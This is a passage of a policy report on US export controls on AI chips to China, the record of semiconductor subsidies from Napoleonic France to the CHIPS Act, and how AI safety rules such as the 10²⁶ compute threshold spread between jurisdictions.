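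The H200 sales were the closest test so far of the dependence theory. Suppliers applied to ship 3.4 million chips, which suggests that many Chinese companies still preferred American hardware, although applications are easy to file and may exaggerate demand. Adopters choose for themselves in Arthur's model, but the Chinese government overruled these companies. If it can do that, the preferences of Chinese developers give Washington less influence over China than the theory predicts.

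The trial came late, however. By 2026 Chinese officials had seen the United States stop H20 sales and allow them again within about three months, and buyers have good reason to avoid depending on such a supplier. Switching between sales and bans probably weakened both the strategy of keeping China dependent on American chips and that of denying it those chips, because each required a consistent policy.

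### Can China make enough chips?

Estimates of China's output of AI chips are poor. In July 2025 Moolenaar compared the 200,000 Ascend 910B chips that Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, was expected to make that year with the more than 14 million AI processors that American companies planned to deploy, about 70 times as many. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* (2025) notes that the 200,000 figure assumed SMIC would make no more than in 2024. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its newer 910C chips in 2026. Each 910C combines two processors like the one in the 910B, so if Huawei met that plan, it would make about six times as many processors as in Moolenaar's estimate.

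China's biggest problem is lithography, the use of light to print circuits on silicon. The best machines use extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and the Dutch government has never let it sell one to China. SMIC makes its advanced chips with older machines, which have to expose some layers several times. This takes longer and ruins more chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, but it had not yet produced working chips.

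Memory is another bottleneck. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed next to the processor so that it can fetch data quickly. Two South Korean companies and one American company make nearly all of it, and the United States restricted its sale to China in December 2024. Huawei said in September 2025 that its next AI chips would use memory of its own design, though making enough of it may be harder than designing it.

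Moolenaar argues that Huawei's progress looked better than it was because it relied on a chip obtained illegally from Taiwanese and Korean suppliers through shell companies. He expected Huawei's next product to be a step backwards once it had to use Chinese factories. He was arguing for strict controls, and later plans suggest more confidence in China. *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh, 2026) reports that DeepSeek intends to train its V5 model mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 in 2027. Other large Chinese technology companies still depend heavily on CUDA for training. The switch that the dependence theory predicts has begun but is far from complete after four years.

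Washington could also allow chip sales while withholding the machines that make chips. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, told senators in June 2026 that controls on chip-making equipment were crucial to keeping the American lead. In 2025 Moolenaar proposed another compromise, which would let American companies sell China chips that were at most slightly better than those it could make in large numbers itself. Nvidia could then compete with Huawei without giving Chinese developers much that they lacked. But setting the limit would require knowing how many good chips China can make, and Moolenaar's own estimate shows how uncertain that is.

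### Smuggled and rented chips

Chinese developers never fully lost access to restricted American chips, so neither theory has been tested cleanly. Reuters examined more than 150 Chinese documents, such as procurement notices and construction contracts, and found projects worth over $3 billion that relied on restricted Nvidia chips. That sum also covers buildings and electricity. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, over an alleged scheme to divert $2.5 billion of American technology to China, according to Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations*. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who had said for years that there was no evidence of smuggling, acknowledged to a Senate committee on 3 December that it had occurred, according to Tom's Guide's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip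 smuggling*.

Rented capacity may matter more. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank that has argued for strict controls, estimates that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Singh takes these figures from Nikkei Asia. On that estimate, cutting off every rental at the end of 2026 would remove about a quarter of the computing capacity available to Chinese developers. For the share to reach a third a year later, rented capacity would have to grow from a third of all other capacity, including chips from Chinese factories, to half of it. The estimate roughly indicates how much capacity the November rule could affect, but it is a forecast that nobody outside the industry can easily check.

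Renting chips to Chinese developers also fits the dependence theory better than selling them does. A Chinese developer that rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia keeps using CUDA, and the machines stay where the American government can put pressure on their owners. The November rule gives up some of that influence to deny China computing power now.

Like CoCom, the new controls depend on other countries' help. According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), the Bureau may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, or make it harder for those countries to buy American technology. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and electricity use. If other governments do the same, tracking AI computing power could become normal, even if the American limit changes.

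### How far behind are Chinese models?

The gap between American and Chinese models has not clearly widened since 2022, although the theory of a compounding lead predicts that it would. Abiri reported figures showing that it was shrinking quickly. Epoch AI, a research group, calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. In July 2026 Moonshot, a Chinese company, released its Kimi K3 model. Many saw it as a major step towards closing the gap between leading American systems and open-weight models, which anyone can download.

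These comparisons do not show that the controls failed. Chinese developers might have caught up with American ones if they had been able to buy all the chips they wanted. They also have ways to make up for having fewer chips, such as more efficient training methods. Some use distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. A developer that copies this way can stay a few months behind with much less computing power, but will find it harder to take the lead.

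The November rule may provide a better test. CNBC reported that month that tighter access to Nvidia chips, together with efforts to limit distillation, could widen the gap through 2027 (Tao, 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*). If officials enforce the rule and Chinese models still keep pace, the denial theory will look much weaker. If Chinese models fall behind, it will still be hard to tell whether the loss of chips or the limits on distillation did more.

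### What China would have done anyway

Chinese leaders wanted their own chip industry long before the export controls of 2022. China created a national semiconductor fund in 2014, and its 2015 industrial plan, Made in China 2025, set high targets for domestic production. Huawei announced its first Ascend AI chips in 2018. So the existence of a Chinese AI chip industry in 2026 does not by itself prove that the controls created it.

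American pressure also began before 2022. In 2018 the United States temporarily banned exports to ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company, and nearly put it out of business. It restricted exports to Huawei in 2019, and in 2020 cut Huawei off from its main chip manufacturer in Taiwan. A comparison of China before and after October 2022 would attribute some effects of these earlier restrictions to the chip controls.

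China's spending increased after 2022. The third round of its semiconductor fund, in May 2024, raised 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), slightly more than the first two rounds together. The controls may have caused some of the increase, but the fund had also grown between its first and second rounds, before the controls.

Chinese demand for chips is better evidence of the controls' effect than Beijing's ambition or spending. Eight years after China created the fund, its technology companies still overwhelmingly bought Nvidia's AI chips, because they worked better and came with CUDA. Official encouragement had won Huawei few customers. The controls, and Beijing's later ban on buying from Nvidia, forced some of those companies to try Huawei. American policy therefore probably did more to give Chinese chipmakers customers than to make China want a chip industry. But Beijing might have imposed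 its own ban once Chinese chips were good enough, even without American controls.

### China's own rules for foreign companies

American chip controls have also influenced how other governments use export controls. China processes most of the world's heavy rare earths, metals used in electric motors, missile guidance systems and advanced chips. In April 2025 it began requiring licences for exports of seven rare earths. On 9 October it announced that foreign companies would also need its permission to export goods if Chinese materials made up more than 0.1 per cent of their value, or if the goods were made with Chinese technology for extracting or processing rare earths. China would not license exports to military users, according to Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare* (2025).

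The American rules on foreign-made goods work in much the same way, but the Chinese threshold was far lower than the usual American one, which is 25 per cent American content, or 10 per cent for some destinations. The timing also suggests that China was imitating the United States. On 29 September 2025 the United States extended its trade blacklist to any company at least half owned by listed ones (Swanson 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*). Ten days later China applied the same 50 per cent test to its own lists.

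But China had been preparing such measures for some time. Its Export Control Law of 2020 already covered re-exports. When China banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024, it also threatened foreign companies that passed them on.

China has adopted the method but does not accept that the United States is entitled to use it. In November 2026 a Foreign Ministry spokesman called the American rule on remote access "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. Each government objects when the other uses the method, so it is not a norm, but companies in other countries still have to plan for such rules from both.

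Neither government enforced its new rule for long. Trump and Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, met in South Korea at the end of October 2025, and each side then suspended its rule until 10 November 2026. On 9 November 2026 China extended its suspension to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The trade truce between the two countries ends on the same day.

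China also extended its suspension of the ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony, a week after its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures against the American rule on remote access. The suspension was due to end on 27 November and now runs to 27 January. In VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank, points out that China has not abolished its controls. Exporters still need ordinary licences, and sales to American military users remain prohibited.

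A suspended rule may suit Beijing better than one in force, because Beijing can threaten to restore it whenever the truce comes up for renewal, while foreign manufacturers feel less pressure to pay for new mines and processing plants. But short extensions also leave manufacturers aware that supplies could stop within weeks. That gives them a reason to look for other suppliers, much as Washington's reversals on the H20 gave Chinese companies a reason to try Huawei.

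## Do semiconductor subsidies create an advantage that lasts?

Governments subsidize chip plants in the hope that the plants will eventually manage without help. Economists call this the infant-industry argument. A new industry has higher costs than its established foreign rivals, but temporary support may give it enough experience to compete alone. For semiconductors, success depends on how much experience lowers costs and whether the advantage lasts once rivals learn the same things or a new generation of chips replaces the old one.

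### What experience is worth

*Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) reports that as much as 90 per cent of output may be faulty early in a chip's life, and that with practice the share can fall below 10 per cent. Economists describe the resulting fall in costs with a learning curve. If unit cost falls by 20 per cent each time a firm's total past output doubles, a firm that has made four times as many chips as its rival is two doublings ahead, so its unit cost is 64 per cent of the rival's (0.8 × 0.8). It can then charge less, sell more and gain still more experience, which is a form of increasing returns.

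This calculation assumes that the rival learns nothing from the leader. Irwin and Klenow tested that assumption on DRAMs, the memory chips that hold data while a computer is working, using quarterly figures for 32 firms and seven generations of chip between 1974 and 1992. Costs fell by about 20 per cent with each doubling of cumulative output. A firm learned about three times as much from making a chip itself as from another firm making one, whether that firm was domestic or foreign.

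Suppose a leader has made 400 million chips and a follower 100 million. In the table, each chip made by another firm counts as 0.3 of a chip made by the firm itself, which is close to Irwin and Klenow's estimates.

| Assumption | Leader's experience | Follower's experience | Leader's cost as a share of follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms learn only from their own output | 400 | 100 | 64% |
| The two firms also learn from each other | 430 | 220 | 81% |
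| They also learn from a billion chips made by other firms | 730 | 520 | 90% |

Spillovers between firms reduce the leader's cost advantage from 36 per cent to 10 per cent in this example. A subsidy that helps one country's firm down the learning curve also helps its foreign rivals.

A new generation of chips may remove the rest of the advantage. Irwin and Klenow found clear evidence in only two of seven cases that experience with one generation of DRAM lowered costs in the next. When 64K chips followed 16K ones, seven new firms entered the market and five left. Each generation lasted three to five years, so Irwin and Klenow expected any gains from subsidies to be "extremely short-lived". However, they had no cost data and inferred costs from prices and market shares, using a model of how the firms competed.

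A newer study, *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2026), gives more reason to expect a lasting lead. It uses the prices that chip designers reported paying between 2004 and 2019 to foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, and estimates a learning rate of 22 per cent. By its estimates, a foundry learned about seven times as much from its own output as from the same type of chip made abroad. A foundry also learned about a new technology from its work with older ones, gaining as much from 1,000 wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut) as from an estimated 180 made with the new technology. An established firm would therefore start each generation ahead of a newcomer.

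The two studies may differ because memory chips are more uniform than the processors and other chips that foundries make. But Goldberg and colleagues could see only the country where a foundry was located, so they treated each country as a single supplier, and some of what looks like a firm's learning from its older products could be learning between neighbouring firms. Their result also depends heavily on what they assume about spillovers. If they assume none, the estimated learning rate is only 4.5 per cent. It rises when they allow for learning from abroad, because China and other latecomers entered the market at low prices, which are then attributed partly to the leaders' experience. Goldberg and colleagues acknowledge that early subsidies could also explain those prices.

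### Cotton spinning under Napoleon

It is hard to show that temporary protection caused an industry's later success, because governments choose which industries to protect and usually protect them throughout the country. Juhász (2015), in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, studied a case in which war determined which regions were protected. In 1806 Napoleon closed European ports to British goods. Smugglers still brought in British cotton yarn, but the routes to northern France became much longer, while those to the south changed little. The north therefore received far more protection from British competition, for reasons unrelated to its cotton industry.

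Juhász counted mechanical spindles in each French department (an administrative region) before and after the blockade. Departments where trading costs rose more had more protection. The difference in protection between a department at the 25th percentile of extra trading costs and one at the 75th predicted an increase in spindles about as large as the average department's whole capacity when the blockade ended.

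The effect lasted long after the war. Each extra spindle the blockade had given a department by 1812 led to about three more in 1840 and five or six more in 1887. The early machines were cheap and wore out in roughly ten years, so surviving equipment can't explain this. Mills in places with more spindles were also more productive thirty years later, which suggests people there had learned something.

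The benefit to the wider economy did not last as long. Juhász (2018) reports that the favoured departments had higher industrial output per person up to the second half of the nineteenth century, "but not later". France kept tariffs on British cotton after 1815, so protection continued after the blockade. The economic history blogger pseudoerasmus (2016), in *The Napoleonic blockade & the infant industry argument*, points out that the French cotton industry was still strikingly backward around 1860 and thinks continued protection was partly to blame.

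A comparison between regions cannot show how much France gained as a whole, since some of the north's growth may have come at the expense of the south, where spinning declined. Juhász's evidence on the national gain is weaker but still useful. French cotton exports grew faster than British ones after the war, and neighbouring countries still had much smaller cotton industries in 1850.

France was also far behind Britain when the blockade began, and its machine-spun yarn cost at least twice as much. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Testing the infant-industry argument* (2018), Juhász said that infant-industry arguments "really only work for countries not at the technology frontier". The United States leads in designing chips but has fallen behind Taiwan in making the most advanced ones, so the argument fits its chip manufacturing better than its chip design. China is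 behind in both, and American export controls protect its firms from foreign competition much as the blockade protected French spinners.

### South Korea's heavy industry

In 1973, President Park Chung-hee's government began a drive to build heavy industry in South Korea, giving cheap capital and exemptions from import duties to industries such as steel, shipbuilding, chemicals and electronics. The drive ended in 1979, when Park was assassinated. Lane (2025), in *Manufacturing Revolutions*, compared the targeted industries with other manufacturing before, during and after the drive.

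Lane found that the targeted industries expanded and became more competitive internationally, and that industries buying their products also benefited. These gains continued after the policy ended, and some appeared only later. As VoxDev's *Manufacturing revolutions* explains, the method assumes that without the drive, Korean industry would have continued along its earlier path. That assumption fails if officials picked industries that were about to grow anyway. The comparison would also exaggerate the benefit if the drive took capital and workers from untargeted industries. Steelworks and shipyards, unlike spinning machines, last for decades, so the gains may have persisted partly because nobody had reason to close the plants.

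The drive was also wasteful. *The Plant-Level View of an Industrial Policy*, a study of individual Korean factories, finds that output and labour productivity grew faster in targeted industries and regions, but that capital and workers increasingly went to the wrong plants. If this misallocation had not worsened, total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) could have been 40 per cent higher by 1980. South Korea therefore gained lasting industries but gave up some productivity, a loss that would not show up in a count of factories or exports.

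### The 1986 agreement and its beneficiaries

Japanese firms made most of the world's DRAM memory chips by the mid-1980s, and in 1985 Intel, which had pioneered them, decided to stop making them. Many Americans blamed Japanese subsidies and government-sponsored research. They feared that a lead in one generation of chips would carry over to the next, although Irwin and Klenow later found little evidence that it did.

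In September 1986 the Japanese government agreed to stop its firms from selling chips below cost. A side letter set an expectation that foreign firms would win 20 per cent of the Japanese market within five years. In April 1987 President Reagan put 100 per cent tariffs on $300 million of Japanese goods because Japan had not complied. The Japanese government then pressed its firms to produce fewer chips. Irwin and Klenow estimate that this had about the same effect as a 25 per cent rise in Japanese costs for 64K and 256K DRAMs. The effect on the next generation, which had just entered production, was much smaller.

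American computer makers had to pay more for memory. The two main American firms still selling DRAMs, Micron and Texas Instruments, benefited from the higher prices, but so did Japanese firms, which sold fewer chips at a larger profit. Samsung of South Korea, which had been losing money on memory since it entered the business in 1983, gained a chance to sell at prices that covered its costs. By the early 1990s it was the world's largest DRAM maker. Samsung had made its main investments before the agreement and might have succeeded without it, but the agreement helped South Korea compete with both the United States and Japan.

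Japan's lead did not last. Its share of world chip sales fell from about half in 1988 to about a tenth in 2019. Elpida, Japan's last big DRAM maker, received public money in 2009, went bankrupt in 2012 and became part of Micron. Even if state support created Japan's lead, that lead did not survive Korean competition in memory and the rise of new products, such as Intel's processors, in which Japanese firms were weak.

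### SEMATECH

The United States tried a subsidy of its own in 1987. Fourteen American companies formed SEMATECH, a research consortium to improve manufacturing methods, and the Defense Department contributed about $100 million a year. The argument for public money, as Irwin and Klenow explained in *Sematech* (1996), was that one firm's research benefits others, so firms left to themselves do too little of it.

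Irwin and Klenow (1996) compared SEMATECH's members with other chip firms and found that members had cut their total research spending by roughly $300 million. This suggests the consortium saved money by avoiding duplicated work. But this finding weakens the case for the subsidy, because firms that save money by cooperating have a reason to pay for the cooperation themselves.

American companies regained the largest share of world chip sales in 1993, and SEMATECH's supporters credited it with part of the recovery. Intel's success with processors and Korean competition in memory probably mattered more. The consortium is a better example of a subsidy ending than of one restoring an industry's lead. Congress funded it for five years and renewed the funding in 1993. In 1994 SEMATECH announced that it would stop relying on federal money by fiscal 1997, and it did.

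### Taiwan's bet on a foundry

The strongest case for chip subsidies is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). In the 1970s a Taiwanese state laboratory licensed technology from RCA, an American electronics company, and built a pilot plant. It then passed what it learned to private firms through licences and spin-offs. In 1987 the government founded TSMC with Morris Chang, a former Texas Instruments executive. The government provided almost half the capital, and the Dutch company Philips provided over a quarter, along with technology.

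TSMC made chips only for other companies, which was new. This let firms design chips without paying for a factory, and it let TSMC combine their orders and gain experience faster than any one customer could. Taiwan now makes about 59 per cent of all wafers that designers order from outside manufacturers. Goldberg and colleagues quote a scholar who describes the government's role in the industry as changing "from that of father to friend", and the state has long since sold most of its shares in TSMC.

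With much official encouragement, several Taiwanese firms also built a large DRAM industry, but it lost huge sums in the 2000s. In 2009 the government proposed a state-backed company to rescue the industry, but the legislature refused to fund it. These memory makers had the same officials, engineers and science parks as TSMC, so the foundry model and the quality of TSMC's management seem to explain much of its success. A government cannot count on getting either by paying a subsidy.

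Foreign technology was just as important. Goldberg and colleagues found no country outside the United States that had developed a chip industry without relying heavily on it. In Japan, the trade ministry decided which firms could license foreign technology and forced changes in 40 per cent of the agreements submitted to it. Korean conglomerates made 22 technology alliances with foreign firms in three years. American companies were willing to share their technology because these countries were Cold War allies and because American antitrust policy encouraged it.

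China subsidised chips for decades with less help from abroad and much poorer results. Hongxin, a company in Wuhan, promised a plant costing almost $20 billion and collapsed around 2020 without producing a chip. Tsinghua Unigroup, once China's best-known chip group, defaulted on its debts in the same year. Every latecomer that reached the frontier had strong state support, but so did many projects that never came close, so the successes alone are little help in predicting whether a new subsidy will work.

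The American chip industry began with public money in the form of government purchases. In 1965 the US military bought 72 per cent of all integrated circuits, and it required contractors to share technology. When a government buys chips, firms gain experience making them, and the government doesn't have to choose which firms will succeed. However, few governments today buy enough chips to have the same effect.

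### Promised, paid and produced

The current programmes are much larger. Their headline figures are usually the amounts governments have promised, which may differ from what they pay. Neither amount measures how many chips the plants produce. Governments announce awards promptly, but payments often appear only in companies' accounts.

| | Promised | Approved or paid | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, CHIPS Act | $39 billion for plants, plus a tax credit | About $33 billion in final awards by January 2025, most of it not yet paid | TSMC's first Arizona plant in volume production since late 2024, Intel's newest since October 2025 |
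| China, national chip fund | 344 billion yuan in the third round (2024) | No full public account | Far below the official target of 70 per cent self-sufficiency by 2025 |
| European Union, Chips Act | €43 billion in public and private money | €5 billion of German aid approved for a TSMC-led plant in Dresden | Dresden plant due to open in 2027 |
| Japan, Rapidus | About 2.9 trillion yen by fiscal 2027 | About 1.7 trillion yen approved by March 2025 | Working test transistors in July 2025, mass production planned for 2027 |

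NBER's *A Global Perspective on Industrial Policy and the Semiconductor Industry* describes the grants, loans and tax credit that the American law of 2022 offered for chip plants. The Commerce Department pays the grants in stages as companies meet construction and production targets. Intel won the largest grant, almost $7.9 billion, but had received only $2.2 billion by August 2025. The Trump administration then converted the unpaid $5.7 billion, and $3.2 billion from a military programme, into a stake of about 10 per cent in the company. By then Intel had delayed its planned Ohio plants until at least 2030.

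The tax credit may cost more than the grants. In 2025 Congress raised it from 25 to 35 per cent of what a company invests in a plant. A $20 billion plant that fully qualifies would earn $7 billion, more than TSMC's $6.6 billion grant for three plants. The credit has no overall limit, so its cost depends on how much companies build.

Europe aimed to make 20 per cent of the world's chips, by value, by 2030, up from about 10 per cent in 2022. The European Commission expected the world market to double in that time, so European production would have to quadruple. In April 2025 the EU's auditors said the target was very unlikely to be met, citing a Commission forecast of 11.7 per cent. Three months later Intel cancelled a €30 billion plant in Magdeburg, for which Germany had promised almost €10 billion. The German government had not paid the money, so the announced subsidy cost it very little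 and produced no chips.

Japan has tried two approaches. It paid up to 476 billion yen towards a TSMC plant in Kumamoto, which makes older types of chip and began mass production in December 2024, less than three years after construction started. Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022, is trying to go straight to the most advanced chips with technology licensed from IBM. It has foreign help, as the earlier Asian successes did, but no experience of mass production and few committed customers. It would start at the steepest and most expensive point on the learning curve.

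Totals for China are the least reliable. Goldberg and colleagues list the national fund under 2014 at $47 billion, which matches the first two rounds combined. They calculate that between 2010 and 2022 China announced $42 of chip support for every $1,000 of its average annual GDP, while South Korea announced $51. They conclude that China was not an outlier for its size. The Chinese figure implies about $500 billion in total, most of which is a market research firm's estimate of provincial spending. Goldberg and colleagues do not know how the firm produced that estimate. Almost all of the South Korean figure comes from packages announced in 2021. The comparison shows that China is far from alone in subsidising chips, but not which country subsidises them more generously.

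### When every government subsidises

Subsidies can cancel one another out. Suppose American and Korean plants can each make a chip for $100, and each government pays $10 of that cost. Neither country gains an advantage, although buyers may pay less. Goldberg and colleagues think a subsidy race could still benefit the world, because it would spread experience among more firms and prevent one or two from dominating. They have not yet simulated such a race. Even if they are right, cheaper chips for everyone would be a poor result for a government that paid subsidies to gain a strategic advantage.

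Their estimates suggest that subsidies have already partly cancelled each other out. After accounting for wages, quality, technology and experience, they found that foundry costs in Japan, South Korea, China, Singapore, Europe and the United States were all between 4 and 7 per cent lower than in Taiwan, and they interpret the difference as subsidies. If they are right, Taiwan led the market while giving its foundries the least help with production costs. But the difference could have other causes, such as cheap land or electricity, and the OECD has found that Taiwan supports its chip firms in other ways.

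Many governments now justify subsidies instead as protection against supply disruptions. Bown and Wang (2024) describe the risk of having so much production in a few parts of East Asia, where a war or an earthquake could cut off supplies. A domestic plant is useful insurance against this even if it never makes chips more cheaply than its rivals. But governments have to pay for this insurance every year, so those who make this argument can no longer expect support to be temporary.

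The United States may need to keep subsidising its chip plants. In 2020 the American chip industry's trade association estimated that building and running an advanced plant there for ten years cost about 30 per cent more than in Taiwan or South Korea. The association, which was campaigning for subsidies, attributed much of the gap to subsidies in other countries. If costs fell by 20 per cent with each doubling of cumulative output, and plants learned nothing from each other, a plant that started with costs 30 per cent higher would need more than twice its rival's cumulative output to catch up.

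TSMC can send engineers and methods from Taiwan to its Arizona plant, so the plant does not have to learn everything itself. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* found, however, that part of what engineers learn while developing a process applies only to the plant where they developed it. The Arizona plant gives the United States a secure source of chips, but most of the experience belongs to a Taiwanese company, which can use it anywhere.

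### Ending the support

Governments have a mixed record of ending support. SEMATECH gave up federal money several years later than Congress had first planned, and Taiwan's government sold most of its shares in TSMC, but in both cases the companies were doing well. Struggling companies are harder to abandon, as Japan found with Elpida. South Korea's drive stopped because its sponsor died. The Bush Center's *The Do’s and Don’ts of industrial policy* concludes from the American record that government help for chips sometimes works, but at a much higher cost than most people realise.

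In March 2025 President Trump called the CHIPS Act "a horrible, horrible thing" and asked Congress to abolish it. Four months later he signed the law that raised the tax credit. That law still required companies to begin construction by the end of 2026 to qualify, a deadline the industry has lobbied to extend. Companies that begin a plant in time will keep earning the credit as they install equipment, so the government will go on paying after the deadline.

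The government's stake in Intel may be harder to reverse than a grant. It gives Washington a financial interest in one company's survival, while the Commerce Department also subsidises its competitors. The agreement lets the government buy another 5 per cent of Intel at $20 a share if Intel's ownership of its manufacturing business falls below 51 per cent within five years. If Intel's shares are worth more than $20, selling its factories would dilute the other shareholders, even if a different owner could run the factories better.

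## Which AI safety rules could become lasting standards?

Unlike a chip subsidy, which ends when the government stops paying, a safety rule can keep spreading at almost no cost to the government that wrote it. Companies may follow it in every market, and other legislatures may copy its text. Since 2023, legislatures have copied a provisional American number into several laws, while governments and companies have postponed or dropped more ambitious commitments.

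### How a safety rule spreads

*The Brussels Effect*, a 2012 article and 2020 book by the legal scholar Anu Bradford, is the best-known account of how EU rules spread beyond the EU. Companies that have changed a product for Europe may sell the same version everywhere. Other governments may also pass similar laws, sometimes because companies that already comply want their local competitors to bear the same costs.

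Bradford set out five conditions for companies to apply one government's rule worldwide. The government's market must be too large for companies to abandon, and the government must have the expertise to enforce rules and the will to make them strict. The regulated activity must be hard to move, which is true of sales to consumers but not of bank deposits. Finally, selling one version of a product must be cheaper than selling several.

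Suppose that complying with a European safety rule worldwide costs an AI developer $50 million, while building and testing a separate European model costs $200 million. The developer will comply worldwide. But if it can satisfy the rule by switching off one feature in Europe, losing $10 million in sales, it will do that instead, and the rule won't affect its products elsewhere.

Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied the idea to the EU's AI Act in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, published in August 2022, before ChatGPT's release and while the act was still a proposal. They expected at least parts of the act to spread in both ways. They thought worldwide compliance was especially likely for "high-risk" systems that large American technology companies sell, such as software for selecting job applicants.

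Their forecast about high-risk systems remains untested, because the EU has postponed the duties on those systems. Other governments have copied the act unevenly. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, has a category of "high-impact" AI that resembles the EU's high-risk one. A comparable Canadian bill lapsed in January 2025. Colorado passed a law on high-risk AI in 2024, but in May 2026, before the law took effect, the state replaced it with one based mainly on notices to the public. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, said the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

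For general-purpose models, Bradford's last condition holds for only some rules. A developer usually tests a model before release and can use the same results everywhere, so one large market's testing rule affects the model that everyone gets. Developers can more easily vary access by market. In 2024, for example, Meta's licence for its Llama 3.2 models excluded people and companies based in the EU from the versions that could interpret images. Rules about how developers test models are therefore more likely to spread than rules about what users may do with them.

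Safety rules could also become lasting through technical standards. Under the AI Act, a company that follows an official European standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal duty, so the engineers who write the standard decide much of what the law means in practice. These standards were late, which was a major reason for the EU's delay. Companies can already seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI within an organisation. If customers start to demand the certificate, the standard could spread without new legislation.

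Governments can also impose conditions as buyers, but they don't always ask for more safety. Anthropic barred government customers from using its Claude models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. In February 2026, after Anthropic refused to loosen those terms, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its models, according to the R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label no American company had received before.

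Insurers helped spread electrical safety standards in the United States by backing a testing laboratory founded in 1894, now called UL. They could do the same for AI by charging lower premiums to cover models that pass an audit, but so far some have preferred to avoid the risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI, and insurers that exclude AI have no reason to inspect it.

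### The history of one number

In October 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to tell the government about any model they trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a type of cutoff called a compute threshold. The order made this threshold temporary and directed the Commerce Department to replace it with better criteria. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had done so.

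By then California legislators had already used the number in SB 1047, a safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. They used it again in SB 53, which he signed a year later. New York's RAISE Act and a federal bill, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), also include it. The Biden administration put it in the AI Diffusion Rule, and South Korea adopted it in the detailed regulations under its AI law.

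| Measure | Compute threshold | Additional test for the main duties | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶ | None | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ | None, but a developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ | Annual revenue above $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
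| New York RAISE Act (2025, amended in 2026) | 10²⁶ | Annual revenue above $500 million | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act (2026) | 10²⁶ | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | A bill that its sponsor is rewriting |

The wording shows that legislators copied one another. The order's phrase "integer or floating-point operations" reappears in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act. The federal bill takes most of its definition of catastrophic risk from California, including the threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Illinois's legislature had passed a safety bill for advanced models, SB 315, by early June 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) treats SB 315 as part of the background to the federal proposal.

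The 10²⁶ threshold outlasted the order that introduced it, and coordination seems to be the reason. Companies knew the figure, and a legislature that chose a different one would have had to defend the choice. New York originally passed a stricter bill with its own cost tests, then amended it to match California's more closely. The figure is a norm among American legislators, but it is far from locked in. Replacing it would still be easy because no company has built equipment around it.

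### How well does computation track risk?

A common estimate of a model's training computation is six times its number of parameters (the values it learns) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in its training data. Meta trained its largest model of 2024, the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, on 15.6 trillion tokens. That works out to about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU's threshold but below the American one. Reaching the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations would take 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips about 14 weeks at 40 per cent of their top speed.

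Training DeepSeek's V3, which used 37 billion parameters for each of 14.8 trillion tokens, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the American one, yet V3 rivalled leading American models on many tests. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that, as developers improved their methods, the computation needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations in October 2023 would have needed about 6 × 10²⁴ by June 2026, which is below even the EU threshold.

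A fixed threshold therefore misses some capable models. It also covers a growing number of ordinary ones, because chips get cheaper and companies buy more of them. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵ operations. More training computation does not always produce a better model. Epoch AI thought that OpenAI had used less for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, its weaker predecessor.

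Compute thresholds also don't account for safeguards. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5, released to the general public, had strong protections against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer protections and was available only to selected partners. Both would fall on the same side of any compute threshold, even though Mythos 5 would be much more useful to a criminal.

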